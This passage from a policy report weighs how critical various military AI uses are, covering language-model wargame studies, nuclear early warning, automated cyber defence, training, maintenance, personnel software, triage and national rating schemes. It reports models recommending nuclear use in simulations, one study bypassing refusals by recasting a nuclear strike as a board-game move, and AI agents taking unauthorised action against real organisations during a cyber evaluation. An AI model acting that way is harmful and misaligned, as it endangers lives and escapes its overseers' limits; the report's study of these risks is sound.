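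A mistaken target nomination can kill the people at one site. A mistaken assessment of what an enemy intends can start or widen a war, even if nobody on either side wants one. An invented example shows how:

1. State A moves missile units for an exercise.
2. State B's software finds that the movement resembles preparations for an attack, and raises its estimate of the danger.
3. B's government puts its own forces on alert as a precaution.
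4. A knows that its exercise is harmless, so B's alert looks unprovoked. A's software raises its estimate too, and A cancels the exercise and disperses its missiles for real.
5. B sees the missiles disperse, and concludes that its first assessment was right.

Every sensor worked and humans made every decision. The error was about intentions, which sensors cannot observe. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting missile launches, but judging whether one is a real threat takes political and military context that the system may lack.

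Faster decisions make such a spiral harder to stop, and so could lead to the escalation that the Airbus engineers feared. If B needs an hour to prepare a strike, A can spend half an hour on the telephone. But if AI helps B prepare in five minutes, A may feel it has to act before the call is over.

The American severity scale already rates one death as Catastrophic, so it does not show how much worse such an outcome would be than a single wrongful strike. But conflicts can escalate without AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how a conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 quickly grew to include Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan. AI advice is therefore dangerous only to the extent that it makes leaders' judgements worse than they would be without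 it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to study what language models would advise. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model chose every nation's actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

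All five models sometimes escalated, and it was hard to predict when they would. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. These models are now long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95%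 of the 21 games.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games that reached a strategic nuclear threat | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents that pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

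GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines might have called it a cautious adviser. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

The rules of the game help to explain the violence. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A state that made a concession while its opponent escalated would therefore lose territory automatically. Under these rules, the absence of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", is not very puzzling. However, the rules did not make nuclear use inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

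### Small changes that alter the advice

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested how much the language of the question matters. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a rival that could not retaliate. The prompt stated that the state's leaders expected to win. It did not mention civilians. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, so the test was whether a model would still hold back.

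Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often. When its side was already winning comfortably, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93%. When it was instructed to write the analysis in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched in 37% of runs.

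These launch rates are a poor guide to a real crisis, where launching would always carry risk. The differences between them are more worrying, because a staff officer might add an instruction about language without expecting it to change the recommendation. Touchent also had to present the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Whether a model refuses may therefore depend on how someone describes the task.

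*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. The researchers work at the think tank CSIS and at Scale AI, which, according to Rivera and colleagues, has worked on military decision software for the US government. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was deciding and gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

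In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. Averaged over the models, the combined rate of threats and use was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference need not be bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies.

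The models' answers also changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked once would get one well-argued recommendation, without knowing that the next run might contradict it. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but agreement between runs would not mean the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

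Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same sensitivity, that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They repeated the peaceful version of the 2024 wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, and found two simple ways to make it less aggressive. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes.

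Their results show that careless use partly explains the early findings. But the score measured only escalation, not whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well. If one added sentence can make a model more peaceful, a different one can make it more aggressive, so a force that relies on such a sentence needs to control who can change it.

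### How human players compare

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had humans play the same scenarios, so their results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people. Both cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others that made this comparison in a wargame about the United States and China without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts, and changed with the details of the scenario. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerised wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use, possibly because computer models gave too little weight to the moral and other non-material consequences.

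Human players are an imperfect standard too, because they know that nobody will die. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares models' choices with what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which makes the models in Payne's games look reckless. But Payne warns that history includes few nuclear crises, and that the taboo against nuclear use might break under pressure that no leader has yet faced.

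Simulations are better at revealing faults in an adviser than at predicting wars. A model that reverses its advice when someone repeats the question is faulty in any setting. But a 95% rate of nuclear use in a game is weak evidence of how likely nuclear use is in a real crisis, where leaders can telephone each other, consult allies or wait. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Newer versions of the models that they and Payne tested may also behave differently.

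### Who controls nuclear weapons, and who informs them

AI advice is most dangerous in nuclear command, because a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody can recall a missile after launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have declared, in differing terms, that people will keep control over any use of these weapons. The other two nuclear-armed states are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge its arsenal.

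China joined the United States in this position in November 2024. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call that a valuable first step but say much work remains. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The seven statements are therefore better understood as declarations of policy than as obligations that another state could enforce.

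These promises also cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On their face, they do not limit AI in early warning, in intelligence assessments or in the list of options that a president sees. If software wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered a launch in response, the state would still have kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

AI is already entering these earlier stages. American early-warning systems use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and Agahi describes Pentagon plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radar and other sources to identify threats. Scharre and Depp think the Pentagon currently gives AI in nuclear operations a low priority compared with AI for planning, intelligence and office work, although work continues on defending nuclear command networks against cyberattack.

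The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the general principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. States could agree, for example, that no warning would reach a leader based on AI analysis alone, or that every briefing would identify which assessments came from software. Such promises would be hard to verify, because no government will let a rival inspect its warning system.

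Diplomatic conditions are also poor, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House still considers AI one of the more promising subjects for nuclear cooperation. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would not be out of date within months.

### Could AI advice lower the risk?

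The best argument for AI in nuclear warning is that the existing systems make mistakes. Technical failures have caused several false alarms, and Agahi describes three ways AI could catch them. It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Northrop Grumman was developing software to do this for the US Space Force in 2024. AI could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor.

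Suppose, using invented figures, that on any given day there is a one in a million chance of a real attack, which the system always detects, and a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. Then only about 1% of alarms are real. If AI removes 90% of the false alarms, about 9% of the remaining alarms are real. That is a big improvement, but acting on an alarm is still dangerous because it is far more likely to be false than real.

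The risk of a mistaken launch is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that leaders act on it. A new system that cut false alarms by 90% would lower this risk unless leaders became at least ten times as likely to act on each one. That might happen if officials kept telling them how accurate the system was. Stanislav Petrov distrusted his computer's warning in 1983, but an officer with a much better computer might trust a false warning.

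AI could also give leaders more time. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and people could use any time that software saves in sorting data to check the result. But leaders lose this benefit if the armed forces use that time to prepare a faster response.

One way to get most of the benefit is to use the software only to identify reasons to doubt a warning, never to issue one. It could report that a sensor looks faulty or that two reports have the same source, while only people looking at separate sensors could declare an attack. A mistaken report of this kind might delay the response to a real attack. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike can tolerate that delay because it could still retaliate hours later, but one that expects to lose its missiles in the first half hour might see the software as a threat to its deterrent and switch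 it off in a crisis.

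## Uses usually rated low: cyber defence, training, maintenance and personnel

Distance from the weapon may be a weak reason for calling a use harmless, because a mistake in early-warning software could start a war even though the software never launches a missile. Yet distance seems to be why the FCAS engineers thought cyber security, operator training and life-cycle analysis relatively uncritical. A fair test of that rating would assume misuse and failed controls for these uses too, and would include personnel decisions and triage of the wounded, which are missing from the engineers' list.

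These may be the uses that an armed force adopts first. Computer Weekly reported that Major General Rupert Jones advised British defence organisations to start in the back office, build confidence, and then move on to uses such as autonomous weapons. Elke Schwarz agreed that AI would help most in the back office, but her reason was that it was not good enough for lethal tasks.

### Cyber defence, from alarms to counter-attack

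"Cyber security" covers tasks of very different criticality.

| Task | What the software does | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anomalies | Reports unusual activity to an analyst | Miss an intruder, or swamp the analyst with false alarms |
| Automatic response | Disconnects machines or locks accounts on its own side's network | Cut off a system that people need at that moment |
| Hacking back | Disrupts the computers that an attack seems to come from | Damage a bystander's computers, or escalate a conflict |
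| Planned attack | Breaks into an enemy's network to spy, disable or destroy | Spread beyond the intended target |

Azzano and colleagues described only detecting anomalies and hostile activity, and their low rating for that task is easy to defend. A false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, and the analyst can ignore it. The best objection is that the software's records could be misused. To detect unusual activity on an account, the software has to record what everyone on the network does, and an officer could search those records to find out which soldier has been writing to a journalist.

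Defenders want AI to respond to attacks as well as detect them, because an analyst may react too slowly. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists automated response among the main ways AI could help defenders. It worked on the publication with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Military researchers are seeking greater autonomy. Defence research agencies in Britain, the United States and Canada formally joined forces on AI and cyber security in 2024, and *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) gives the goal of this research as fully autonomous defence with less need for human intervention.

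But a defensive response can do as much damage as an attack. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about false alarms in power grids, water treatment and financial clearing. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe an invented case in which an automated defender sees a program renaming large numbers of files on an important server, as ransomware does. It cuts the server off, ends all sessions and freezes the account. But staff had approved the renaming as part of a data migration, and the defender has shut down a service that customers were using. In a related real event, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a faulty update to security software crashed millions of Windows computers, though Kang and colleagues acknowledge that no automated defender was reacting to a false alarm.

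On a military network, the server might carry the link to an armed drone in flight. Disconnecting the server would have the same effect as enemy jamming.

The software should be surer of an intrusion before disconnecting some machines than others, and the threshold for a single machine can change with what it is doing. Let *p* be the probability that an intruder controls the machine, *A* the harm that disconnection would prevent if so, and *D* the harm that disconnection would do. Disconnecting is worthwhile only if *pA* is greater than *D*, so *p* must be greater than *D*/*A*. Suppose disconnecting the drone server would prevent 100 units of harm if an intruder controlled it. If disconnection does 10 units of harm while the drones are in their hangar and 80 while they are flying, the software needs to be more than 10% sure when they are in the hangar and more than 80% sure when they are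 flying. An alarm that is right 30% of the time would therefore justify disconnection only while the drones are in their hangar.

Kang and colleagues would therefore give each automated defender an operational design domain that states which machines it may act on, at what times, with what data and by what means. The defender could isolate a single computer without approval if staff had rehearsed reversing this. Two people would have to approve actions that affect identities or customer services. Kang and colleagues also propose measuring human control as the probability that a qualified person can override an action within a set time, which is more informative than saying that someone is on the loop. They tested the framework only on invented scenarios, so nobody knows yet how well it works in a real operations centre.

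Research agents are not ready for such responsibility. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an agent that had learned by trial and error kept the combined losses from attack and defence lower than a simple hand-written rule did. But it was so sensitive to false alerts that the researchers considered it far from practical for a real organisation. They also warned that automated agents may give attackers new openings. For example, an enemy who knows how an agent reacts could fake an intrusion so that the agent disconnects its own side's network. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no formal guarantee that automated responders remain safe when manipulated in this way, although commercial products already resolve many incidents within seconds.

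In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, the legal scholar Haataja (2024) explains that blocking traffic on one's own network is lawful. Hacking back is much harder to justify. Haataja imagines a program called Chaos that defends state A, traces an attack to state B and disrupts computers there. Before using force in self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that B was responsible, that B's operation amounted to an armed attack, that blocking the traffic would not be enough, and that the response was proportionate. Some of these judgements are political, and Haataja doubts that anyone can program them. A state can violate the ban on force without intending to, so an honest mistake would not excuse it.

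Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, compare cyber defence with air defence. The Patriot shootdowns show that defenders can badly misidentify a target even when they can see it on radar. In cyber defence, a hacker can route an attack through a hospital's computers, so a program that automatically strikes back could hit the hospital. If the hospital's country has a similar program, the two could escalate before officials from either side contact each other.

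Haataja considers automatic hacking back legally riskier than a planned cyber attack, because planners can study their target beforehand. Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli program, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant without real-time human control. It spread to other countries but did no damage there, because its makers had written it for one configuration of machines. An AI given only a goal and the freedom to choose its methods would be less predictable. Planned attacks are still highly critical because they are meant to do harm.

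### What the 2026 models change

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two general-purpose OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. They had no human help, and the network had strong security controls and no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

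The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and, unlike most real ones, did not use cloud services.

Even so, the result makes one reason for not worrying about military cyber agents look weak, namely that they would be too fragile to work without constant supervision. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) considers this objection and also whether agents would be too large and noisy to escape detection. The test is less informative about detection, because the network's machines had automatic protection but nobody was investigating what was happening.

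Cheap, fast attacks also put pressure on defenders to let software respond without waiting for approval, which moves armed forces from the least critical cyber task towards a more critical one. A model that can find and close gaps in its own side's network can probably exploit the same gaps in someone else's, so the difference between defence and attack depends on what people allow the model to access.

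Those limits can fail even during testing, which most people would rate as safe. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

The FCAS engineers' low rating dates from 2020 or 2021. It still holds for spotting anomalies, provided that someone limits who may search the records, but not for software that acts by itself on a network connected to weapons.

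### Training

There is good reason to rate training uses low, because nobody dies in a simulator and an instructor can correct a trainee's mistakes before they matter. But this reasoning does not account for what trainees learn in the simulator and carry into their later work.

A flaw in a training simulation can contribute to deaths years later. In November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus flew into the wake of another jet, and the co-pilot worked the rudder pedals so hard that the tail fin broke off. The aircraft crashed in New York, killing 265 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2004 that the airline's training had contributed. One simulator exercise had briefly suppressed the simulated aircraft's response to the controls, which could have led the co-pilot to overestimate the effects of wake turbulence and the force needed to respond. The flight was civilian,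 and the simulator's flaw did not involve AI.

AI could introduce subtler flaws into training simulators. Suppose real recognition software is wrong once in 20 times, but the simulated version is always right because its developers built it from the simulator's own data. A trainee who completes 500 rounds should have seen about 25 errors but has seen none. This trainee, who is supposed to provide human control, learns that checking wastes time and develops automation bias. Crews who train in a simulated town without civilians would similarly learn not to look for them.

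Instructors can make trainees less likely to accept the software's errors by putting mistakes into the exercises and rewarding those who catch them. The criticality of training software depends on the job it teaches. It is low for a course on filling in forms, where errors are a nuisance, but higher for one on approving strikes, because every crew that takes the course could learn the same error.

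### Maintenance and supplies

Maintenance software usually advises a mechanic, who can inspect the part before deciding. If the software wrongly reports a fault, the force loses some time and money.

Missed faults are the serious danger, because they can bring down an aircraft. Mechanics are a safeguard only if they keep inspecting, but the engineers called this use "reduced life cycle cost", and one obvious way to cut costs is to inspect less. Suppose a mechanic finds a certain kind of crack 80% of the time and has three chances before it becomes dangerous. If the inspections are independent, the mechanic misses only 0.8% of cracks. Now suppose new software finds 95% of them, but the other 5% are in places without sensors. The software will miss those however often it looks, so replacing the inspections with it would let through about six times as many dangerous cracks. Using both would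 be safest, but wouldn't reduce the number of inspections.

False alarms matter too, because people learn to ignore a system that raises them. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported that missing or inaccurate records in the F-35 fighter's logistics system could cause it to signal that a safe aircraft should be grounded. Squadron leaders sometimes flew the aircraft anyway. They may well have been right each time, but the habit could lead them to ignore a correct warning.

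Supply software also sets priorities between people. Suppose six spare parts are available. Each fighter at one base needs one part, and each rescue helicopter at another needs two. A program that maximises the number of aircraft ready to fly will send all six parts to the fighters, since that gives six aircraft instead of three. Wounded soldiers may then wait longer for a helicopter, even though nobody decided that rescue matters less. A supply officer would probably notice this with six parts, but with 60,000 the officer would need to know which allocations to check.

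### Personnel decisions

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists personnel software, alongside systems that apply physical force, as an example of AI that needs additional governance, because it directly affects people. The ministry includes it even though recruitment, postings and promotion seem far from combat, people can usually appeal, and a wrong decision about a promotion injures nobody. The ministry also warns that skewed data can lead to unfair outcomes even when a human makes the final decision.

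Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool. An army that trained a similar tool on its past promotions would have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because some armies kept women out of combat posts until recently.

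Personnel software could also change how a force fights. One officer might approve 95 of 100 proposed targets in a shift, while another reviews 40 and rejects 12 of them. If the software scores them by output, it will recommend the first for promotion. After some years, the people who approve strikes will be those who seldom refuse, even though no one has changed the targeting system or its rules.

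Deliberate misuse is the strongest argument against a low rating. A government that planned to use the army against its own citizens could use personnel software to rank officers by how likely they were to obey, based on their messages, friends and past complaints, and then promote the most obedient. It could also identify soldiers who might refuse to take part in a massacre and move them to a supply depot beforehand. Like population surveillance, this use would score Negligible on the American severity scale, but it could still be more critical than most weapons.

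### Triage of the wounded

ATRACT, a British research project, is developing a drone to help battlefield medics with triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* (Lee, Kenning and colleagues) describes the system as advanced decision support that leaves legal and ethical judgements to the human operator. Few people would group it with target recognition, probably because its purpose is to save lives.

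But both kinds of software rank people, and the ranking can decide who dies. Lee and colleagues require the drone to rank by clinical need, so that a badly wounded civilian comes before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. The same rule protects wounded enemies. A commander short of troops might prefer to treat those who could soon fight again first, and would only have to change a setting to do so. Medics who see only the finished list might not notice the change.

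Errors could create the same disparities without any bad intent. Most data on battlefield injuries come from fit adults, but children normally breathe faster and have a faster pulse, so software trained on soldiers could misjudge their condition. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed a similar bias in civilian software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted medical spending, and hospitals had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

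The ATRACT checklist requires that medics can override the drone, repeat the assessment and trace how it reached a recommendation. Using these safeguards takes time, which medics lack when triage matters most. Still, slow or overworked medics also make mistakes, and a drone that finds a casualty nobody had seen does good even if its ranking is poor, so finding casualties should be rated as less critical than ranking them.

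Lee and colleagues also ask whether the drone could help medics understand their surroundings without becoming a source of intelligence, which would breach the Geneva Conventions. A drone that can locate wounded people can also reveal where their unit is, so its ethical criticality depends partly on who else receives the pictures.

### How harmless parts become dangerous together

The triage drone illustrates why Azzano and colleagues doubted that anyone could sort uses into clear-cut categories. They also expected the uses to converge "almost inevitably" towards more autonomy in parts of the system.

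Data from these uses, such as a maintenance record or a medic's video, may do no harm where it is, but another program can use it to help choose a target. If the account of an outdated record is correct, the strike on the school in Minab began with a database that was not kept up to date, and hardly anyone would call such clerical work ethically critical.

Training software can also be reused. An AI opponent in a flight simulator has to learn to outmanoeuvre a human pilot, and engineers can develop that skill for a real aircraft. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By 2023, agents from the same line of research were flying a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, against a crewed F-16. DARPA had intended this from the start and tested the agents again. A force in a hurry might repurpose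 a simulator's software without retesting it.

Finally, several minor tools can together remove a human check without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose an army intercepts a phone call. One program transcribes it, a second translates the transcript, a third summarises the translation and a fourth decides which summaries an analyst sees first. Each looks like an office tool, and the UK Ministry of Defence exempts common office tools from its directive when the resulting material carries little risk. Previously, a linguist would have listened to the whole call and might have noticed that the speaker was joking. Now an analyst reads a two-line English summary about a planned attack, so a human is still in the loop even though nobody has listened to the call.

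### From a camera to a strike

The following chain is invented. It uses several of the low-rated tasks and ends in an attack.

1. Maintenance software extends the time between calibrations for a drone's infrared camera, because cameras of this type rarely drift. This one has drifted, and makes warm metal look hotter than it is.
2. The maintenance database lists the camera as healthy, so supply software sends the only spare to another base.
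3. Security software checks the camera's data for signs of tampering. The drift was so gradual that the software has adapted to it and raises no alarm.
4. The drone films a four-axle construction vehicle that has been standing in the sun. The recognition software interprets the heat as a sign of a launcher ready to fire, and gives that label a score of 83%. With a sound camera, the score would have been 40%.
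5. The shared map shows a launcher, with a green symbol for a healthy sensor beside it.
6. An officer who knows that bad cameras cause errors looks at the symbol. In the simulator, green always meant that the picture was reliable. The officer approves the strike, and the missile kills the driver.

The officer had time and authority and did check, but the check only repeated the maintenance software's original mistake. In the workshop, this software looked like index 5 on the American scale. The same code belongs at index 1, like recognition software that a crew cannot check, once an officer relies on its green symbol to approve a strike and has no other way to check the camera.

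A support system's link to a strike matters most when an error can pass through it unnoticed and alter a decision to use force. A wrong green symbol can do this because it changes what the officer believes without any sign that something has failed. A strike also depends on electricity, but people notice a power cut, so it would be absurd to call every power station an ethically critical weapon component.

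### Rating the whole chain

The natural reply to the argument from connections is that a force can still sort its uses by rating chains of tools instead of single tools. The British Ministry of Defence already requires part of this: its staff must consider how failures could cascade from one system to another, and re-examine human control whenever the context of use changes. In the camera example, reviewers who worked backwards from the strike would eventually trace the green symbol to the maintenance software.

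Such reviews take a lot of work. Heesen and colleagues wanted a new rating for every combination of AI systems, and the eight FCAS uses alone allow 28 pairs and 247 combinations of two or more. Most of these will never occur, but someone has to work out which ones do. Updates add more work. If a chain has ten components and each is updated every two months, the force has to review the chain again 60 times a year. Some components also belong to companies or allies that won't explain how they work.

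A higher rating also takes up senior people's time. In Britain, AI with the highest ethical risk goes to the Ministry of Defence's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers, while organisations within the ministry can approve minor and moderate risks themselves. If every tool inherited the rating of the most dangerous decision it could affect, senior officials would have to approve even routine items such as calibration schedules. Like an officer who has to approve a strike every ten seconds, they would soon start to sign without reading.

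It is often easier to break the chain. If the crew points the camera at a plate of known temperature before each flight, a mistake by the maintenance software can no longer reach the officer unnoticed. The check takes a minute, and with it the software may deserve its low rating. But such a check protects only connections that somebody has identified, and the programs that transcribed and summarised the phone call may not appear on anyone's diagram of the targeting system.

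## How defence organisations rate their use cases

A large force cannot trace every way that camera data might lead to a strike before it buys a piece of software, so it needs a quicker way to decide which uses deserve close attention. Britain rates each use, and the rating determines the level of approval it needs. Other organisations give project teams a list of questions, or sort uses into fixed groups. These methods can give quite different results for the same system.

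### Ratings and approvals in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, known as JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers back-office software as well as weapons. It requires these steps:

1. At the outset, the project team assesses the use against five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability.
2. The team judges how severe the possible harms are and how likely, and combines the two into one rating.
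3. The rating determines who has to approve the use.
4. The team repeats the assessment if the project changes in a way that could alter the risk.
5. If the system is causing severe harm, or significant harm is imminent, the ministry must halt it safely until the risk is manageable.

| Rating | Who approves the use |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
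| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore end up with a minister, even if its cost is far below the usual threshold for senior approval.

The British approval level depends on residual risk, so a use that would do 100 units of harm without controls and 5 with them counts as a 5. This is partly reasonable, because the approver has to decide about the system the force will actually use. But the FCAS engineers were worried about what happens when human control fails, and the British rating is calculated as if it works. A simple remedy would be to record both figures and move a project up an approval level whenever the gap between them is large.

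The directive partly compensates by singling out two groups of uses for "special attention": AI in kinetic effects, and novel or contentious applications. Teams must refer such uses and other projects to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership", but it is unclear whether this condition applies to all of them or only to the other projects. If it applies to all of them, a kinetic use with a low rating needs no referral. The narrower reading is safer because every kinetic use would be referred, including weapons whose low rating depends on controls that might fail.

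The ministry refuses to publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something, so the same concept could be delivered well or badly. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could succeed by following the process. The argument is good for target recognition, which may be acceptable with enough time and a second sensor, but poor for software that ranks officers by how readily they would obey an order to fire on a crowd, because no better design would make that purpose acceptable.

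### The five-question triage

Part 2 of JSP 936 contains the toolkit that teams use to work out a rating. It is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, one of the training cards on AI ethics that a team at King's College London developed for the ministry. However, another card, *The UK's AI Principles*, reproduces the toolkit's opening questions. In shortened form, they are:

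1. What is the system for, and which human decisions will it replace, support or inform?
2. Why use AI and not something else?
3. Whom could the system affect, directly or indirectly, for good or ill?
4. Where will people use it, under what time pressure, and with which other systems?
5. How might it fail, how might people misuse it, and what would happen if nobody used it?

The fifth question improves on the FCAS sorting because every team has to consider misuse, whether its software recognises targets or schedules repairs. The fourth question could prompt the makers of a maintenance tool to consider the targeting map that displays their data, if someone on the team knows about the map.

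A government scientist described the rest of the process to the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts and officials, in September 2024. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), the team answers the questions itself, using a library of earlier cases, and logs benefits, risks and safeguards. If the ethical risk scores medium or higher, the team should consult specialists and people with a stake in the system. High and very high scores also require more senior approval, with support from ethics experts.

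The labels in these accounts don't match. JSP 936 has five ratings from minor to critical, the minutes mention medium, high and very high, and the training card lists only critical, major, moderate and minor, omitting "severe". A severe risk goes to the second permanent secretary and a major one does not, so a team using the card might rate a severe risk as "major" and send it to the wrong place.

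### Questions without a score

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the checklist that the FCAS engineers tried, produces no rating. An expert group appointed by the European Commission finished it in July 2020 as a voluntary check for AI in general. It has seven sections, and an earlier version contained 131 questions. Azzano and colleagues applied two sections, on transparency and accountability, to target recognition and found about 90% of the questions fully applicable.

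That figure shows that questions written for civilian AI also make sense for a weapon system. It doesn't measure how critical target recognition is, since questions about transparency might apply equally well to payroll software. The engineers also postponed the sections on human oversight and technical robustness, the two closest to their own concerns. They recommended that the recognition software's developers answer the questions themselves, with help interpreting them, and left open whether ALTAI needed changes for defence.

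The case of the drone operator who loses her video link comes from an annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), which takes a similar approach. The annex lists the good and bad effects of the drone's autonomous mode on the task, the operator, her team, her organisation and the wider system of standards and regulation. For example, the software can steer more precisely than a person in the final approach, but may perform worse in poor light. The operator may have less to do while the link works, and much more to worry about once it fails. Other soldiers may feel uneasy with an armed autonomous drone overhead. Such a list helps a team find harms it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't weight them, so it can't show whether this drone deserves more scrutiny than another system.

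NATO also started from principles, adopting six for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and governability. It set up a review board for data and AI the following year. In 2023 the board began work on a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that their projects comply. A certificate may be useful evidence of quality, but it would have to specify the use as well as the product.

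### The Australian method

Australia's method came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 people from 45 organisations. In Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, the organisers set out 20 topics and three tools, which are not official policy:

- **A checklist** has the team describe the military setting, the decisions that the AI supports, how people work with it, and the safeguards against misuse. The team also has to involve suitable experts and test the system.
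- **A risk matrix** has a row for each ethical issue. The team estimates the risk, decides what to do about it and by when, names someone responsible, and records progress.
- **An assurance plan** is for larger projects whose ethical risk is above a certain threshold. The contractor explains how it will meet legal and ethical requirements.

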